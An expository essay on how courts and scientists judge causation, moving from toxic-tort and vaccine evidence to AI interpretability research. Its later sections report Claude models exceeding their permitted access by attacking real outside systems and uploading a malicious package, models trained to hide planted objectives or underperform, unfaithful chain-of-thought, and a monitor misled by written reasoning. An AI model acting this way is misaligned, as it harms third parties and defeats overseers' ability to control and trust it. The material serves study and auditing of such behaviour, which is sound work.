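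A second wearing was not always the same exposure as the first. Several washes reduce the amount of any water-soluble chemical, and the chemicals varied widely between garments and even between parts of one garment.

In June 2026 the appeals court ruled against 74 American employees in *Zurbriggen v. Twin Hill Acquisition, Inc.*, adopting the trial judge's reasons for excluding their two experts. The experts could not name a chemical, or a group of chemicals, that would produce the range of symptoms. Laboratory tests for the airline had found some chemicals that can irritate skin or cause allergies, but at levels the laboratory considered too low to do so. Some of these were common in perfumes and could have come from the wearer. The experts did not identify a harmful dose and argued instead that any exposure was enough. Winston & Strawn's *Toxic Tort Takedown* (2025) explains that the trial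 judge would have accepted that argument only with proof that no level was safe for sensitive people.

By September 2017, the union had recorded 4,638 complaints from 3,962 of the roughly 26,000 flight attendants it represented. But two unions had urged staff to file reports "regardless of whether [employees] had experienced a reaction", according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Mind the Gaps* (2025), so the number of complaints could rise without more people becoming sick. The airline's own injury logs are open to the same doubt. They listed no skin disorders among its flight attendants in 2015 and 87 in 2016, 83 of them attributed to the uniform. That increase needs an explanation, but it occurred among staff who had heard a great deal about the uniforms.

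The employees also argued that a defect could be inferred from the injuries alone, as it can from a brake failure. The court replied that brakes do not normally fail without a defect, whereas itching, headaches and sore throats have many causes, and some of the employees' own doctors had endorsed other explanations.

The demands for a chemical and a dose are harder to justify than the demand for unbiased data. A good on-off test can show that a garment harms its wearer before anyone knows which ingredient is responsible, just as SAMSON showed that tablets provoked symptoms whatever was in them. Such a test also makes a threshold dose less important, because each restart exposes the person to the amount that ordinary wear delivers. But the plaintiffs had no such test, so chemistry was the only way left to connect the cloth to the symptoms. They also had to prove that the uniforms were defective,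 and a garment can cause symptoms without being defective.

A dermatologist could have tested the skin complaints simply by taping coded pieces of unworn uniform and ordinary cloth to an employee's back and having a colleague who did not know the code examine the skin over the following days. Using unworn uniform would have ruled out perfume and detergent as causes, and the ordinary cloth would have been the placebo. NIOSH suggested that dermatologists consider testing employees with persistent rashes in this way. Of the 50 employees who contacted the agency, four had had patch tests for contact dermatitis. Two tests were negative, one showed an allergy to a preservative found in the uniform and in many cosmetics, and one reportedly showed an allergy to unnamed chemicals in the uniform. As far as the agency knew, nobody had been tested with a piece of the uniform.

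Patch tests miss some allergies, and they could not have settled the complaints of fatigue, breathing trouble or thyroid disease. But positive blinded tests in a few employees with rashes would have been better evidence of causation than thousands of complaints.

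## How far a known mechanism can be trusted on its own

A patch test can show that a uniform harms the skin even if nobody knows which chemical is responsible. In many lawsuits, by contrast, an expert can explain how a substance might cause an illness, but nobody has seen it do so. Judges disagree about how much such an explanation proves, partly because lawyers use the word "mechanism" for evidence that varies widely in strength.

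### A story, a pathway and a trace

A mechanism is weakest when an expert joins known facts into a sequence that could lead from the exposure to the illness, but nobody has tested the sequence. Carlini's account of how manganese might have triggered a welder's Parkinson's disease was of this kind, and arguments from a related drug, as in the Parlodel litigation, usually are too. The body has so many interacting parts that a resourceful expert can find a route from almost any chemical to almost any organ, and often a route to the opposite result as well.

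A laboratory pathway is better evidence, because researchers have seen the substance produce certain steps in cells, animals or volunteers. This shows that those steps can occur, at least under the conditions of the experiment, but the later steps may not follow. In *Kennedy*, for example, studies had found that bovine collagen can make patients produce autoantibodies, a hallmark of lupus. But healthy people can have autoantibodies too, according to the chapter on biological mechanisms in the Institute of Medicine's *Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (2012).

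A trace is physical evidence, in the injured person, that the suspected cause did the damage. Rival causes would not have left a good trace. A kidney stone made mostly of triamterene is a trace. The acetaminophen in Benedi's blood showed only that he had taken the drug, so it was not a trace. The appearance of his liver came closer, but the defence could still argue that a virus had produced it.

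### How a committee graded 158 suspected vaccine injuries

In 2009 the agency that runs the US vaccine injury programme commissioned the Institute of Medicine to review the science on most of the injuries people were claiming for. The institute's committee reached 158 conclusions, each about one vaccine and one suspected harm. For each, it graded the population studies and the mechanistic evidence separately before combining them.

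The committee graded the evidence from population studies as high, moderate, limited or insufficient. A high grade required at least two studies with negligible flaws that agreed on whether the risk rose, fell or stayed the same. The committee graded mechanistic evidence as strong, intermediate, weak or lacking. A strong grade required at least one published case in which the committee concluded that the vaccine had contributed to the harm, along with clinical or experimental evidence of a fitting biological response. An intermediate grade required at least two cases in which the vaccine might have contributed. A case report counted only if it named the vaccine, included a doctor's diagnosis and gave a reasonable interval between the two.

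The committee could rate the evidence no higher than "weak" if a mechanism had support from laboratory work but no convincing patient case. It was sceptical of test-tube findings and held that resemblance to the natural infection was never enough by itself.

Strong mechanistic evidence alone was always enough to establish a cause, and so was a high grade for population studies that showed an increased risk. Only population studies could count against causation, because failing to find a mechanism does not show that none exists.

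| Conclusion | Pairs | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincingly supports causation | 14 | 13 on strong mechanistic evidence, with limited population studies or none; 1 on strong population studies plus mechanistic evidence |
| Favours causation | 4 | 1 on mechanistic evidence alone; 3 with moderate population evidence |
| Favours rejecting causation | 5 | Good population studies that found no increase, with weak mechanistic evidence or none |
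| Inadequate either way | 135 | Mostly weak evidence of both kinds |

The last group makes up 85% of the pairs. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *IOM Consensus Report* (2011) gives the same figure of 135 and reports the committee's overall view that vaccines cause few health problems.

For eight of the 13 findings that rested on mechanism, the committee had no population study good enough to use. These eight appear to support plaintiffs who have no such studies, though all 13 harms are unusually easy to attribute. In five, the live virus in the vaccine infected patients, and laboratories had identified the vaccine strain in them. Two, fainting and an inflamed shoulder, came from the injection itself. The other six were anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, each after a different vaccine.

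Anaphylaxis seldom leaves a trace that identifies its cause. A positive skin test shows that a patient is sensitive to a substance, not that the substance caused the reaction, and doctors often cannot test for the chemicals the body releases during an attack. But the reaction is fast, so its timing is evidence of the cause. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 people have anaphylaxis from any cause each year. If 10 million people receive a vaccine, chance alone would produce about half a case in the hour after the injection. A handful of well-documented cases in that hour is therefore hard to dismiss as coincidence. The committee accepted the meningococcal vaccine as a cause on the basis of a single case.

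Few claims that reach court are like this. Multiple sclerosis, for example, has no known trace and can begin at any time. The committee found the evidence on it inadequate for every vaccine it considered.

### Measles virus in a boy's brain

The best of the 13 findings concerns measles inclusion body encephalitis, a fatal brain infection that can follow measles by months or years in people with weak immune systems. The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine contains live, weakened measles virus. The committee found no population study of whether the vaccine can also cause the disease, but it found five publications about patients who developed it after vaccination.

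In all five cases, the timing suggested that the vaccine was the cause. The timing was misleading in two of them. Tests on those two patients had found wild measles virus, so the Institute of Medicine gave the reports of their cases no weight.

*Measles inclusion-body encephalitis caused by the vaccine strain of measles virus* (Bitnun and colleagues, 1999) describes the case that settled the question. A 21-month-old boy who had seemed healthy and had no known contact with measles developed prolonged seizures eight and a half months after his MMR vaccination. Doctors found that he had very few of the white blood cells that kill infected cells. A sample of his brain contained measles proteins, and an electron microscope showed particles shaped like those of measles virus. The researchers sequenced parts of two of the virus's genes. Both matched the vaccine strain exactly, and one differed from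 the same gene in the most closely related wild viruses known. The boy died 51 days after he was admitted to hospital.

The remaining two publications were weaker because neither identified the viral strain. One described a two-year-old with HIV whose brain contained particles that looked like measles virus, and the other described a girl whose brain tested positive for it. The committee rated the mechanistic evidence as strong based only on the boy described above, and limited its conclusion to people with a demonstrated immune deficiency.

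One patient was enough because the test could have given the opposite result, as it did in two of the five publications. The realistic alternative was an unnoticed wild infection. Suppose a laboratory would find the vaccine sequence 95% of the time if the vaccine was responsible, and once in 1,000 times, through contamination or a mislabelled sample, if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 950, which raises a starting probability of 10% to 99%. The last step, from virus in the brain to fatal disease, was already known from natural measles.

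Like the triamterene stone, the virus in the boy's brain proves both specific and general causation, but it doesn't show how often the vaccine does this. Under the committee's rules, the finding would have stood even if large studies had shown no increased risk, because the effect could be real but very rare. Suppose 10 in a million people develop some brain infection each year and a vaccine adds one more. The relative risk is 1.1, which hardly any study could detect, and by the formula (RR − 1) / RR the vaccine accounts for 9% of the cases among vaccinated people. That average is irrelevant to a patient whose brain contains the vaccine virus. In a court that follows *Norris*, such a trace is about the best evidence a plaintiff could offer against negative studies.

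### The heart drugs that worked and killed

Most plaintiffs have no trace, so their experts argue from a laboratory pathway or a story. Cardiologists once relied on a pathway that seemed much better supported than those in the lawsuits above.

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats starting in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths and prescribed them.

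The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. It was a double-blind trial that began in 1987 at 27 centres, according to the registry record reproduced by Veeva. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats were initially suppressed went on to the next stage, in which chance decided who received an active drug and who received a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

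| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), causing one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths.

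The drugs suppressed extra beats in every patient compared, because the investigators had admitted only patients who responded this way. Extra beats are also associated with a higher risk of sudden death, but it was a mistake to infer that removing the beats would remove the risk. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients were at only moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

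Doctors could hardly have discovered the danger from their own patients. About 3% of the placebo group died within ten months, so a death on the drug looked like a death from the heart disease it was supposed to treat, and the patient's heart tracing would have shown improvement. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) cites an estimate that such drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

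### Why a real pathway can mislead

Encainide and flecainide evidently did harm that outweighed the benefit of suppressing extra heartbeats. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the investigators' final analysis, still described the mechanisms behind the extra deaths as unknown. An expert who reasons from one pathway assumes that no other pathway works against it, and studying the first pathway more closely can't test that assumption.

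Howick's other example is hormone replacement therapy, which was expected to protect women's hearts because oestrogen appeared to improve blood lipids, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. Observational studies supported this expectation, but in 2002 a large randomised trial found higher rates of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer among women who took the hormones. The observational studies had also found that women who did not take hormones were more likely to be murdered. Hormones do not prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers now think the therapy protects younger women and harms older ones.

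For a court, it matters whether opposing effects occur in the same person. If a drug narrows a patient's arteries by one route and widens them equally by another, it does that patient no harm. But suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patients would die without treatment, and that a drug saves seven of those 10 but kills five others who would have lived. Eight in every 1,000 treated patients then die, so the relative risk is 0.8 and the drug looks protective, but it caused five of the eight deaths. General causation is therefore true of this drug, and specific causation is more likely than not for a patient picked at random from the eight. Even a good study of overall death rates would not reveal this, because it measures only the net change in deaths.

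CAST therefore gives more reason to doubt mechanistic predictions of a drug's overall effect than mechanistic claims that it can injure someone. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a product does more harm than good, but does have to show that the harmful pathway leads to the injury in at least some people. Laboratory evidence of a pathway usually doesn't show this.

Dose often limits what a known mechanism can prove, too. Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025), in *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, explain that every chemical, even water, is harmful at some dose. They distinguish a hazard, which is a chemical's ability to cause a kind of harm, from a risk, which also depends on how much a person is exposed to. An experiment at a nearly poisonous dose demonstrates a hazard. At ordinary doses the effect may shrink, or vanish if the mechanism operates only above a threshold. Regulators often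 act on toxicology alone because the risks they try to prevent, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, are usually too small for population studies to measure. Such precautionary action does not show that a chemical injured a particular person.

Applying animal findings to people creates a circular problem, which Howick and Aronson take from the philosopher Daniel Steel. To know that an effect in dogs will occur in women, a researcher has to know that the mechanism works the same way in both. But a researcher who already knew how it worked in women would not need the dog studies. Researchers can avoid this circularity by comparing the two species at the steps where they are most likely to differ. No expert for the plaintiffs in *Rider* made this comparison.

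### Whether proof of a cause needs both kinds of evidence

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, hold that to establish a cause, scientists need evidence both that it changes how often the effect occurs, which usually means a correlation, and that a mechanism links the two. Without a plausible mechanism, they argue, a correlation is likely to be spurious, like the one between storks and births. They note that doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented deadly fevers after childbirth, arguably because there was not yet a germ theory to explain it.

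Howick draws the opposite lesson from the Semmelweis case, because mothers died while doctors waited for a mechanism. Aspirin relieved pain for a century before anyone knew how it worked, and general anaesthesia is still not well understood. Howick thinks a tightly controlled comparison of patients is often enough to prove causation without a known mechanism.

Mechanism seems useful for rejecting absurd results. In one randomised trial, hospital patients had shorter stays and fevers if someone prayed for them, even though the prayers took place at least four years after admission. Anyone who thinks causes come before their effects will disregard the trial. Howick would disregard it too, but for statistical reasons, because the differences were tiny and it was unclear whether the researchers had chosen those outcomes in advance.

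Howick accepts that mechanism can support a claim by itself if researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, know how they behave under treatment, and allow for their complexity and the role of chance. The main example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, so it should make breathing easier, and Howick questions whether the trial that later confirmed this was ethical. But the example still depends partly on population evidence, because clinical studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and rarely causes serious harm. Mechanical reasoning had to supply only the last step, from a smaller goitre to easier breathing. Parlodel's critics would probably have accepted an argument in which only one such step lacked direct evidence.

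Williamson replied that Howick had misread the thesis, which requires evidence that some mechanism links cause and effect, not an argument from the mechanism's details. A randomised trial, he said, can provide that evidence. Howick answered that this reasoning is circular, because a trial can provide evidence of a mechanism only if we assume that every effect has one. Howick added that Williamson also asked for evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, and so seemed to concede that such evidence is enough to establish causation. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari attributes part of the disagreement to ambiguity in the thesis, including about how much evidence of a mechanism it requires.

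Later versions of the thesis are more cautious. Williamson's *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* states that one "normally" needs to establish both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for it. Smoking remains the most awkward case because, as the philosopher Michael Wilde acknowledges, scientists seem to have established that it causes lung cancer before they established how. More recently, Williamson's *Is causal inference just statistical inference?* has defended the two-part requirement as a safeguard against findings that other researchers cannot replicate.

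A 2018 handbook by Parkkinen and colleagues, *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, turns the thesis into a procedure. Assessors write out the proposed mechanism, look for studies of each step and for anything that might counteract the mechanism, and grade it on a scale from established to ruled out. They grade the correlation separately, and the causal claim can rank no higher than the lower of the two grades. Applying this procedure to Parlodel would have separated the well-supported early steps from the unsupported later ones, as Roney did in *Rider*.

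The vaccine committee, by contrast, required at least intermediate mechanistic evidence before it would accept a single population study, however good. This is close to Russo and Williamson's view. But the committee required no mechanistic evidence if there were two or more good studies, and no studies if the mechanistic evidence was strong. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the boy with measles virus in his brain provided both kinds of evidence, because he would not have had that infection without the vaccine. This seems right, and it is why a trace is so much more useful than a pathway to a court, which has to decide what difference the exposure made to one person. A pathway shows only how the exposure might have made a difference.

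### A hormonal theory in the Mirena litigation

Mirena is a contraceptive device that sits in the uterus and releases a synthetic hormone, levonorgestrel. More than 850 women sued its manufacturer, Bayer, claiming that the hormone had given them idiopathic intracranial hypertension, an uncommon condition in which fluid builds up around the brain and raises the pressure in the skull. It usually causes headaches and, in extreme cases, can cause blindness. Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal trial court in Manhattan addressed general causation first, because every claim would fail without proof of it.

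Some of the women's seven experts proposed ways that levonorgestrel might raise the pressure in the skull. The hormone attaches to receptors for male sex hormones and to receptors for hormones that control salt and water. Both kinds are present in the choroid plexus, the brain tissue that makes cerebrospinal fluid, so levonorgestrel might cause that tissue to make too much fluid.

Each of those facts has some scientific support, but the theory that connects them was speculative. The two sides disputed whether levonorgestrel activates or blocks the second kind of receptor, and these two actions would be expected to have opposite effects. Scientists also do not know how the disease arises. Some think that the brain makes too much fluid, but more think that the body fails to absorb it, in which case a theory of overproduction would not explain the disease.

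Body weight made other evidence hard to interpret. Excess weight and weight gain increase the risk of the condition, and doctors often recommend Mirena to heavier women. In one study, 63% of its users were overweight or obese, compared with 48% of women of reproductive age. If excess weight multiplied the risk by ten, Mirena users would have the condition about 25% more often than other women even if the device were harmless. Many cases would also occur by coincidence. Mirena use had reached about 142 million woman-years by May 2017, so a background rate of 1 in 100,000 a year would produce some 1,400 cases among users.

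In October 2018, Engelmayer excluded all seven experts. No published study had concluded that Mirena causes the condition, and the proposed mechanisms could not make up for this because they were untested hypotheses. He also found that experts who claimed to weigh the evidence as a whole had not applied their methods reliably. The National Law Review reports that he then dismissed every case for lack of proof of general causation, and that the Second Circuit affirmed both the exclusion and the dismissal. According to Midpage's summary, the 2020 appeal ruling rested on substantially the same reasons as Engelmayer's.

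The result is easier to defend than some of the Parlodel rulings. The product had tens of millions of users, so a case-control study that recorded weight was feasible, and the women could not argue that their injury was too rare to study. They could fairly object that Bayer was better able to pay for such a study.

The Second Circuit's *Rutledge* decision of July 2026 might help similar plaintiffs a little. According to the law firm Lowenstein, the court told judges to "strike a middle-ground" in scrutinising experts, which the firm reads as an attempt to limit overzealous gatekeeping. But the plaintiffs in *Rutledge* had population studies, so a proposed mechanism only had to help show that an association was causal. The Mirena experts had to rely much more on their mechanism to show causation.

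## What examining an AI model's internals shows about why it acted

Researchers can read and change the numbers at every step of a language model's computation, see whether its behavior changes, and then restore them. The Mirena experts could not run a similar test by switching a patient's hormone receptors off and on to see whether the pressure in her skull changed. Working out what a model's numbers mean is harder than reading or changing them.

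### Activations and the ways of studying them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. Dozens of layers adjust this list in turn, partly by drawing on earlier tokens, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They depend on the input, whereas the weights, which determine how each layer adjusts the list, stay fixed once training ends.

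A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A concept such as "Texas" usually corresponds to a pattern across many activations, called a feature, and each activation takes part in many features. Researchers have several ways of studying these patterns:

- **Probes** are simple classifiers that predict something from the activations, such as whether a user's request is harmful. If a probe works, the information is present in the model.
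- **Ablation** removes a component, for example by replacing its output with zero or with its average, to see what changes in the model's answer.
- **Steering** adds a pattern. A researcher might subtract the activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones, and add the difference while the model is writing.
- **Activation patching** copies activations from one run into another.
- **Circuit tracing** maps the route from input to output on one prompt, showing which features influenced which others.

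A probe can detect information inside a model, but it cannot show that the model uses that information. Ablation, steering and patching are experiments, so they can show that a component affects what the model does. A circuit map is a hypothesis until someone tests it with one of those experiments.

### Replacing Texas with California

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic carried out such a test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a small Claude model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first have identified the state as Texas. Their circuit map suggested that Texas was an intermediate step. To check, they did the following:

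1. They ran the Dallas prompt and recorded the features that seemed to represent Texas.
2. They ran a similar prompt about a city in California and recorded the features that seemed to represent California.
3. They ran the Dallas prompt again with the same words, but suppressed the Texas features and inserted the California ones.
4. The model answered "Sacramento".

Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta" in the same way. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would have made little difference.

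Suppressing the Texas features resembles dechallenge, and restoring them resembles rechallenge. The experiment is much better controlled than the medical version because researchers can copy the model and restart it from exactly the same state, whereas a patient's illness may change between doses. A copy also has no memory of earlier runs, so it cannot learn to expect a result the way participants in the statin trial did. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but researchers can run hundreds of copies with and without the change and compare how often a given output appears. The runs without the change provide the background rate, which a doctor with one patient lacks.

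The result was also more specific than a symptom that fades and returns. Random damage might easily have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but it would have been very unlikely to make the model name the capital of the state the researchers had inserted.

Restarting a drug is in one respect a better test than inserting a feature into a model, because the doctor gives a dose that patients actually take. Researchers may insert a feature at several times its natural strength, or create a combination of features that no ordinary text would produce.

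### How often the methods work

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a map covers only part of the computation, and tracing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. An AI agent may work for ten hours or more and take more than a thousand actions, so nobody could trace a whole run this way.

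Circuit tracing also depends on correctly dividing a model's activations into features. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild those activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that these features would match the concepts the model uses. Circuit tracing uses a close relative of this tool, so doubts about sparse autoencoders also apply, to some degree, to circuit tracing.

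In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes, which are simple and need little compute, did better, and the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the tool at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods could achieve similar results.

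These comparisons measure usefulness, and a tool can be accurate without being the best detector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested accuracy more directly, using artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to divide into features, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

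The DeepMind team has since moved away from complete reverse-engineering and towards methods that researchers can test on a concrete task, as Neel Nanda described in his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of his examples was a case at Anthropic where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a different Anthropic tool, which consists of two trained networks. One describes an activation in ordinary words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Anthropic scores the pair on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. As the score improves during training, the descriptions become more informative.

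The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth. A false sentence could remain if it helped the second network or did not hinder it. Even a true sentence would only show what information is present, as a probe does. Researchers would need to intervene to find out whether the model acted on that information.

### Searching for behaviour that someone has planted

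Researchers can test these tools by hiding a problem in a model and seeing who can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of the four found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

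The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. This suggests that more access helps investigators, but it is weak evidence for interpretability. Because the successful teams could search the training data for clues, the game does not separate the value of examining the model's internals from the value of examining its training data. With only four teams, it could not have measured either very precisely.

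Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

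With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0% by having another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three examined the model's internals.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

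The investigating agent was part of the problem. In one set of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. In another case, the model was cheating on programming tests. The autoencoder pointed to the format of such tests, a clue that a better investigator might have used, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

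The new natural language tool was not among the 13 sets. In a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with the tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without the training data. This partly answers the question the 2025 game left open. But the result comes from one benchmark chosen by the tool's developers, and *AuditBench* shows how much results can vary with a model's training.

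Studying a model only from the outside is not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which investigators without access to the models' internals failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because the brief extra training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model.

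### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

Several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when both are 1. It might multiply the inputs, or add them and check whether the total exceeds 1.5. Both methods give the correct output for every possible input. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm could pass tests based on interventions.

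An engineer can often use an explanation that isn't the only possible one, as long as it correctly predicts what will happen when someone changes the model. This is less satisfactory when two explanations predict the same actions but suggest different faults. For example, one might suggest that the model processed a warning incorrectly, and the other that it detected the warning but proceeded anyway.

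Ablation can also miss a real cause, because other components may compensate. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how a small model, GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified three components that copy the name "Mary" into the answer. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other components took over that had contributed little before. A researcher who used only ablation might have concluded that the three components were unimportant.

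The opposite error occurs when an intervention creates the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. One tool in *AuditBench* steered models towards honesty. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone. The animal experiments at nearly poisonous doses in *Rider* raised a similar doubt.

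A model's account of its reasoning may not match its computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how their model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two. When they asked it how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is more useful than an explanation given afterwards, but it can leave out a cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Comparing answers with and without the hint revealed a cause that the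 written reasoning usually omitted.

### Why Claude models attacked real systems

Anthropic has had to investigate a case in which nobody had planted the cause beforehand. During cybersecurity tests, several of its Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The instructions for the tests stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic wanted to know why these models acted as they did on these occasions, which is a question of specific causation.

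The company's first answer, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation, so the models seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. By then it had found a fourth incident, but it studied only the first three in depth. It read the transcripts, stopped copies of a model partway through to ask questions, reran copies from edited transcripts, and examined activations.

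In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of output the original had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

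Those two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. In 27% of the original model's actions, its reasoning did not address the matter. In the other 72%, it described the output as part of a simulation, so the context had evidently changed how the model interpreted the same evidence.

The reruns tested what would have changed the models' actions:

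| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Reasoning that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the test stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was real | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | 90% stopped |
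| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Internal research model | A real company's name replaced with an invented one | Reruns in which it backed off fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement that the target was real, inserted into its reasoning | 100% backed off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% acted against it, compared with 69% without the record |
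| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% acted against it, mostly by only reading data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% acted against it |

The same outcome had different causes in different models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so its actions depended on whether it had permission. The research model's actions depended more on evidence that the target was real. It stopped in the original run once it recognised a real company, but the 5.5% figure suggests that this was partly luck.

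In the Opus 4.7 reruns, the model acted against the company's system three times as often without the notice as with it. If the notice never provoked an action that would not otherwise have happened, the formula (RR − 1) / RR implies that it would have prevented two thirds of the actions the model took without it. This is a better estimate than a court usually gets, because the two groups of reruns were identical except for the notice.

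The missing notice was only one of the causes, though. The incidents also needed an open internet connection and a model willing to go outside its task, and Anthropic accepts that they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The company blamed the models' part on recklessness in pursuing the task and on biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that the models had other goals or had tried to hide what they did.

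### How much the internals contributed

Examining activations added little to these conclusions. Anthropic used two tools to check whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it did not write down. One measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Patterns for words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2% in comparable text, a ratio of only 1.4.

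The other tool was the natural language autoencoder. The model referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the tool produces the same description when a model has no doubt that it is in a simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that the tool can also invent things.

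The company made this kind of comparison for its research model. The tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued its task. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if the second group consisted only of the 15 remaining answers to the same question, the difference proves little, because at a rate of 10 in 210 there would be a 48% chance of finding none in 15. Anthropic called the evidence from Mythos 5's internals inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive.

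The investigators said they trusted the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet relying on the written reasoning had led to the mistaken diagnosis in July. The written reasoning also misled one of the company's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

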